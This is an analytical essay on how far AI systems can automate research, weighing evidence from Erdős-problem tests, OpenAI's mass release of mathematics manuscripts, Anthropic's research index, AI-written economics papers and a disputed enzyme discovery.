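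The company's experience supports both sides. Human review became the weak link, as Jones and Tonetti's model would predict, but managers began to automate it within months. An elasticity of 0.25 describes how companies worked while people did most of the checking, and it may be a poor guide to how they will work once AI does it. Review could also be automated in research where a computer can check the result. In fields where a mistake takes years to show up, managers would have less reason to trust an automated reviewer.

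### Decades of reorganisation

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology is also an argument about bottlenecks, but theirs are mostly in organisations. Narayanan restated it in a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He describes four stages in which AI models gain new abilities, companies turn these into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and whole industries restructure themselves. He claims the last stage takes decades and has not really started even in software, where people took up AI agents early.

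His main precedent is the electric factory. He thinks companies that expect AI agents to be drop-in replacements for workers are repeating the mistake of factory owners who swapped their steam engines for electric power but changed nothing else. A software company, for example, might have to stop selling one program to millions of customers, because each customer could have a program made for it. He offers this only as speculation, since nobody yet knows what the restructured industries will look like.

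The argument has become more conditional since Narayanan and Kapoor first made it, or at least Narayanan now states the condition at the start. He says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he does not think anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

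That may well be true of people in general, but researchers' work could change well before the average hospital or bank had reorganised. Narayanan himself says that AI researchers and software engineers are having to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he and Kapoor had been advising. The slow stage in his account therefore delays the benefits of research more than it protects researchers.

### Research first, or everything else?

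Epoch AI draws a different conclusion from these bottlenecks. It expects AI to accelerate growth greatly, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, but mainly by taking over ordinary work rather than research.

Epoch AI's argument starts from the small share of past growth that it can trace to formal research. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to research by private firms, and Epoch AI adds a similar amount for public research and for benefits that spread beyond the firm, bringing the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more equipment per worker, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so automating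 all labour would be worth much more than automating research alone.

The one-fifth figure is probably too low. Firms buy more equipment partly because research has made it worth buying, and Epoch AI counts that equipment separately. If capital earns a third of income and grows in line with output, a 0.4-point contribution from better technology eventually adds 0.6 points to growth, or nearly a third of the total. Epoch AI accepts that its data may understate research. But it notes that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, estimates from Bloom and colleagues imply that a given percentage increase in research spending would be worth only about half as much as the same increase in labour.

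Epoch AI also predicts that many people outside research will lose their jobs to AI before AI can do everything a researcher does. A system that could do all of a researcher's work would need to handle equipment, work with colleagues and complete long projects, and by then it could do most other jobs as well. This would help with weak links, because AI systems could build the laboratories, chip factories and power stations that research depends on.

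The prediction is more convincing for medicine than for AI research, which needs far less physical work. A researcher at an AI company may spend the whole day at a computer, and the company has strong reasons to automate its own research first. If AI systems took over that work early, they could still run short of chips, which Epoch AI thinks would probably end any acceleration based on software alone. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments were 0.7, the figure Epoch AI cites for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the acceleration would fade before AI software became ten times as efficient.

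## How much research does AI do today, and what do people still contribute?

AI systems now do most of the work on some research projects, mainly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Where no such check exists, the few careful tests so far have found the systems' work well below the standard of a good human paper.

"AI solved it" can describe very different divisions of work between AI and people, so for each result it matters who chose the problem, who did the work, who checked it and who judged its value. Many of the most striking results also come from companies that sell AI and choose which results to publish.

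### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Some proved easy, while others became central to whole fields. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 of those were still unsolved in August 2026. For the test in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked the 68 he considered the most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

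AI systems had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and worked without human help or internet access. A separate program then checked that the answer proved or disproved the exact statement in question. A person chose the problems and judged their value in advance, and AI did the mathematics.

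Of the five models that Epoch AI tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It proved one conjecture and disproved another, each in about 15 hours and for less than $250. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, it solved three more. The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because translating a proof into Lean can be a large project in itself. An earlier AI proof of a different Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

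Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test in *FrontierMath Erdős* partly because earlier demonstrations of AI mathematics had not been systematic. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. A company that reports only the cost of its successful attempts can make AI research look far cheaper and more reliable than it is.

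Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by 29 October 2026, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The count would include any problems that people solved. Still, a quarter of the list was solved in about two months, whereas Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. OpenAI had no say in which problems were on Bloom's list, so this is better evidence than the company's own list of successes would be.

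### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

OpenAI had already published a smaller set of results in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that AI generated the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. Some mathematicians thought the results were less original than they had first seemed. According to Scientific American, the key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

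On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published results cover about 9 per cent of those problems, but the model's success rate may be higher, because it may also have solved problems that OpenAI thought too minor to include. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argued that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

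It is unclear who chose all the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to take over the choice of questions as well, at least in mathematics.

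Some of the claims are very large, including one about the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie where a quantity called the real part equals one half. The model's paper rules out zeros with a real part greater than seven eighths. This falls well short of the full hypothesis, but Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had achieved this partial result would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

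About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that those without Lean proofs could contain mistakes. It withdrew three a day after releasing the 722 manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says an internal audit found the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

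Those 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors may be much higher, because nobody could have checked most of the rest in so short a time. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had consulted about the release, did not endorse the findings.

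Even correct results may be of little use to mathematicians who cannot follow them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

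### What a Lean proof leaves open

A Lean proof can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it does and that the accompanying paper explains the same proof. Two of OpenAI's most famous claims had problems at this step.

The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that in three dimensions these equations can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into Lean and verify it. People chose the problem, partly out of rivalry. OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium problems after hearing that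 Anthropic had already solved at least one of them.

There is a dispute over how much of the work was the model's own. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider worry that researchers may not be able to use AI companies' tools safely on unpublished work. If the allegation were true, the proof would be much weaker evidence that AI can replace mathematicians.

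A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied only the paper could therefore spend months on an argument that no computer had checked.

The second case is Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the forces between particles. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof and asked a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics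 does not add up*.

The committee later released the Lean code with an assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objected that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Woit's post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but anyone can check this point against the official description. If he is right, OpenAI's announcement claimed too much, even if the Lean proof is entirely correct.

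OpenAI was more open about another of its October results. It announced that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a computer must take to solve some problems, and published both the argument and a Lean version. Three specialists agreed to coordinate the checking, according to Inc. Russia. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999.

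People therefore do much of the work of interpreting AI mathematics, but AI may soon do more of it. Woit noted that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations. The purpose of mathematics may be harder to hand over to AI. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems could undermine that purpose. Someone who does mathematics to understand it would have little use for a list of true statements that nobody understands.

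### AI research, as the companies measure it

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude leads this work under human supervision, so even a share of 100 per cent would not by itself mean that AI had replaced Anthropic's researchers.

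Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If these models overrate Claude's part in a project, the index is too high. Outside raters could test this by rating a sample of the same projects. Even if they found that the index was too high, its rise from February to August might still be real.

Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is unsurprising even with an AI system leading a quarter of the work, because the work people still do limits total output. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work infinitely well while people did the rest as before. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output would rise by only 35 per cent. Even at an elasticity of 1, making that share of the work ten times as productive would multiply output by about 1.8. The finding also fits Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that each point of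 capability makes research 9 per cent more productive, below the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

Surveys of staff are another common source of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

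OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern also rests on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents that need this much help can still save a researcher a good deal of time, but someone has to notice when they need it.

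In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. If he is right, the steep gains on public benchmarks have not carried over to the company's everyday research. This is one outsider's interpretation, but it is based on figures from OpenAI, which has a strong incentive to report improvement.

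### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that most demonstrations of automated AI research use tasks that a computer can score. One such task is rerunning the analysis in published papers from their code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems' success rate on this task rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

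Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on a more ambitious task of this kind. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Several agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and were scored on how well the strong model then performed. Their developers reported that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. People chose the problem and the scoring method, the agents did the research, and a computer checked the result. An agent with a good score to aim at doesn't have to judge for itself whether its findings are worth knowing.

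Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana AI sent three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewing at AI conferences is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, it estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

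Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the research questions behind two papers that separate teams had written for NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables can handle well. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had about six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for its experiments. Members of the original teams then graded the agent's papers.

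They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few ways of detecting the change from the model's internal workings and concluded that no method could succeed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents handled all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People helped only by fixing one software bug, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

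The agents' early hypotheses were also reasonable, and both graders noted that these closely resembled the graders' own first ideas. But the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. On the question about personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

Each agent could send its drafts to another AI system that acted as a referee. In fifteen rounds of review, the referee never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones next to trivial ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. A person might have helped a lot just by saying which objection mattered most.

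The graders thought a few minor findings in the papers were interesting. For example, training a model on harmful content can make it misbehave more widely, but one agent found that training on a sinister style of writing, without harmful content, did not.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI can do open-ended AI research, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The results also support the view that AI is a normal technology, and that view's leading proponents, Kapoor and Narayanan, were on the research team. But the team published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could judge. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

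Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of the more capable models that have appeared since. Their result may not hold for long, given how fast AI improved at mathematics between August and October. They say they do not know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a known score. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents with poor judgement could still automate a large part of the work.

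### A thousand economics papers

AI agents can also produce complete economics papers. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation, in which agents use public data to estimate the effects of government policies. One finding is that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially reduced investment in construction. People designed the project and chose the kind of question it studies, and the agents do the analysis.

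Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of these papers, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. The verifier found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, some bad enough to invalidate the main result. The project carries a warning against using its papers to make policy.

For comparison, The Economist and Refine, a company that checks research, examined 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. They found 4,158 problems, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

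The checks found serious errors eight times as often in the AI papers as in the journal papers, but that ratio is not a reliable comparison of AI and human economists. The two checks used different systems, which may distinguish minor errors from serious ones differently. A person also reviewed the serious errors in the journal papers, which may have removed some false alarms. Finally, the journal papers had passed referees and editors who reject most submissions, whereas nobody had screened out the worst AI papers. A fairer test would run unpublished papers by people and by AI through the same check, after removing anything that showed which was which.

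Other studies in the article suggest that AI's ideas are weaker than its execution. One compared the project's papers with published ones and found that they differed mostly in their ideas. In another, Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute had an AI referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones on qualities such as the novelty of their questions. The AI papers scored higher in fields with a large literature than in neglected ones, while the human papers scored equally well in both. An AI referee may favor what AI writers do well, so its grades are weaker evidence than a human's would be.

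AI is already good at reproducing other people's research. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues gave AI systems the raw data and a description of the method from 48 social-science papers and asked them to reproduce the results. When the results differed, the AI was at fault about as often as the original paper. With better models, the original paper was at fault in a larger share of these cases.

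An AI agent can quickly analyse the same data in hundreds of ways until one appears to show an effect by chance. Economists guard against this by checking whether a result holds up under reasonable changes to the data or method. Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell calculate that a human author's paper needs about 50 such checks, but an agent's would need about 7,000. A reader may also have no way of knowing how many analyses an agent tried.

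### More papers on fewer topics

These tests concern AI systems that write whole papers. Most scientists use AI as a tool, and there is far more data on that use. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026, *Nature*) examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier.

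AI probably did not cause all of that difference, since ambitious scientists with good funding may be quicker to adopt new tools. Most of the papers predate the AI agents described above, so the study is weak evidence about whether AI will replace researchers. The scientists in it chose the problems, did much of the work and judged one another's results, as structural biologists continued to do after AlphaFold.

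Across science as a whole, however, research using AI covered about a 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. Zampa's AI economists also did best on topics that already had a large literature. Each scientist may gain by moving to such topics even if science loses by neglecting others, so the number of papers could rise while people learn less about the neglected questions.

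Individual discoveries are harder to assess because it can be unclear how much the AI found and how much people had already told it, as with Anthropic's disputed claim about an enzyme system.

### The evidence by stage

The table groups the evidence by the five stages of a research project, from choosing a question to deciding what to build on. The companies' reports and the independent findings are in separate columns.

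| Stage | Companies' own reports | Independent findings | Evidence for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | OpenAI: people still set its research priorities | Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems | Weak |
| Forming a hypothesis | OpenAI: AI generated the arguments behind its August proofs | Kirgis and colleagues: the agents' first ideas resembled the experts', but in economics AI papers fell short mainly on ideas | Moderate |
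| Testing it | Anthropic: Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research, under supervision. OpenAI: more than half of successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed intervention | Epoch AI: GPT-6 Astra solved five of 68 hard problems without help. Kirgis and colleagues: agents did all the engineering | Strong for work on a computer |
| Checking the result | OpenAI: an internal audit found the errors in its manuscripts | Lean checks proofs reliably, but people found that one did not match its paper. AI referees spotted many real flaws and ranked them badly | Strong for formal proofs, moderate elsewhere |
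| Deciding what to build on | OpenAI: people judge which ideas and results to pursue | Kirgis and colleagues: agents dropped good ideas early and kept going with poor ones | Weak |

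## Would AI still need new knowledge from people?

The AI systems that solve Erdős problems and run experiments learned to do so largely from what people had written, much as human researchers do. It is still unclear whether they also need people to keep supplying new knowledge. If they do, research by AI would slow down as people left the field.

### What models take from people

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would have used all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

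People then show the model what a good answer looks like. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. The contractors preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. As models improved, ordinary contractors could no longer correct them, so AI companies turned to specialists. Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 experts a total of over $1.5 million a day.

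Researchers don't write down everything they know. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using only published articles. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, though such contact did not always help. An AI system trained on the articles would lack the same knowledge. Developers can get some of this knowledge by paying experts, and scientists now also describe unpublished work to chatbots when they ask for help with it.

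### Libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) conclude from this dependence that it is a mistake to think of large models as independent minds. In their view, the models give people a new way to use information that others have gathered, as writing, print and libraries did.

Their comparison with markets explains why a model can do more than a library. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without knowing that it happened. The price leaves out most of the detail, but it lets people coordinate on a scale they could not manage by talking. A large model similarly compresses a vast amount of text into a form that people can search, rearrange and combine. In their example, somebody who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing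 indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

On this view, a model passes on knowledge, while people and other animals can also test beliefs against a changing world and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones, where research takes place.

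Combining old knowledge can still produce discoveries. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, suggested how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after years of work but had not yet published it. Penadés later said that everything the system needed was already in print, in separate places. If new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, as Weitzman proposed, a technology for searching the whole published record could contribute a great deal without being an independent mind.

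The argument is strongest for a model that only imitates text. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle seek truth as people do, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from doing so. Since then, developers have trained models much more heavily on whether their answers are right, and agents have run their own experiments. Farrell and Shalizi maintain their view in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Even if they are right, AI could still replace researchers, because a system does not need its own motives to do research.

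### Who found the enzyme system?

A model's contribution can be hard to separate from what people already knew. For example, Anthropic's announcement *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes. They picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one enzyme, in a virus that infects bacteria. It recognised that the repeats resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial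 defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims that Claude appears to be the first to recognise the repeats and a neighbouring protein as parts of a larger system. The company's human scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNA molecules. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

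Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group had been studying them since. He says the group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

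Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Recul also quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who points out that Anthropic's preprint has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists.

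Both sides could be telling the truth. Scientists often make the same discovery separately, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). An outside auditor could look for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts in Claude's training data. Another test would be to repeat the search with a model Anthropic trained before he uploaded the drafts, but he has worked with Claude for about three years, and a model that old might be too weak.

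Even if Anthropic is right on every disputed point, Claude relied on DNA that people had sequenced and an experiment they had run. It also needed the published work on CRISPR to see why the repeats were interesting. If Mestre is right that his drafts could have helped, Claude may have relied on people's most recent work too. He is now winding down the projects he shared with Claude and moving to other AI models. Other researchers might respond by sharing less with AI companies or keeping results secret for longer.

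### Learning from results

AI systems can also learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025).

Silver and Sutton argue that a system that only imitates people cannot go far beyond what people know. A model trained on expert answers from 300 years ago would have explained physics with Newton's mechanics, and no amount of extra text from the period would have given it quantum theory. To get past the errors in its training data, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and revise its theories. Silver and Sutton also warn against rewarding a system according to an expert's opinion of its plans, because it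 then cannot discover a plan that the expert underrates. They want rewards to come from consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or a material's strength.

The clearest evidence that AI can do without human examples comes from Go. DeepMind trained the first version of AlphaGo partly on games between people. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did in chess. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

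The method also works in mathematics. DeepMind gave its AlphaProof system about 100,000 formal proofs, and the system generated another hundred million through reinforcement learning, with the proof checker Lean verifying each step. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. But R1-Zero started from a model that had already been trained on trillions of words, and its reasoning was so hard to follow that DeepSeek added human-readable examples when it trained the next version.

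AI systems need knowledge recorded by people to get started, except in games, but they can then gain knowledge that nobody gave them. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes programs, runs them and keeps the best, found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 grids of numbers in 48 multiplications. The best previous method of the same general kind, from 1969, took 49. People chose the problem and wrote the test used to pick the best programs.

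How far this can go depends on how quickly and reliably a system can find out whether it was right.

| What the system tries | What checks it | Usual wait | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move in Go | The rules and the final result | Minutes | Very little |
| A formal proof | A proof-checking program | Seconds to hours | The statement may not mean what people intended |
| A computer program | Running it on tests | Seconds to days | The tests may miss a fault |
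| A new material | Making and measuring it | Days to months | The measurements may be hard to interpret |
| A new drug | Trials in patients | Years | The trial may miss rare or late effects |
| A research question | Other researchers' later work | Years to decades | People may disagree about its value |

Automated laboratories apply the method to physical experiments. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that robots in Berkeley had made 41 of the 58 new compounds they attempted, in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software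 assumed. A system that learned from those results would also have learned the software's mistakes.

An AI system could get better at interpreting measurements too, perhaps by predicting the result of a second kind of test and checking the prediction. So the need for human judgement in the table's fourth row may be temporary. The need in the last row is harder to remove, because people disagree about which knowledge is worth having, and no measurement can settle that. In Silver and Sutton's own proposal, people still help set goals and say whether they are satisfied with the outcome.

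### When models learn from models

As AI systems write more of the web, new models increasingly train on text written by older ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

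When each AI model is trained on text written by the one before, rare information disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions some unusual disease, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor gets no information about it. Each generation can lose more rare information, and none can recover it from the generation before.

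This result depends on throwing the original data away. Even in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, keeping 10 per cent of it made the damage much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after ten generations ten times the original. If the data accumulate, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, times the original, and it never exceeds 1.65 times however many generations follow. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

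However, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) later found cases in which making as little as 1 per cent of the data synthetic meant that larger datasets eventually stopped improving the model. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) points out that researchers have used "model collapse" in eight different ways. An error can stay within a limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, and still not shrink as a developer adds data.

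Models have improved greatly since 2024 even though the web contains more AI text, so the most alarming predictions of model collapse have not come true. Developers keep old data and filter new data. They also train on AI output that a computer has checked, which can contain real information because the check rules out wrong answers. Collapse is therefore a weak reason to think AI will always need people. But old data and filters cannot supply facts about a disease that doctors first saw last month, which a person or an instrument still has to observe.

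### If people stop adding to the common stock

Programmers used to put much of what they learned on Stack Overflow, a website where anyone can ask a technical question and read the answers. At its peak in 2014, they asked about 200,000 questions a month. DevClass, a news site for developers, counted 3,862 in December 2025.

The number was already falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI is not responsible for all of the decline. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to these sites within six months. Good questions declined about as much as poor ones,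 so ChatGPT was not replacing only the easy ones.

Programmers may be learning as much as before, but the solutions they work out with chatbots usually stay in private conversations. The AI company may be able to learn from these conversations, depending on its rules, but other programmers and rival companies cannot. The same could happen in research if scientists worked out problems privately with AI. The Stack Overflow figures cannot show whether it has, because scientists, unlike most people who answer programming questions, have careers that depend on publishing.

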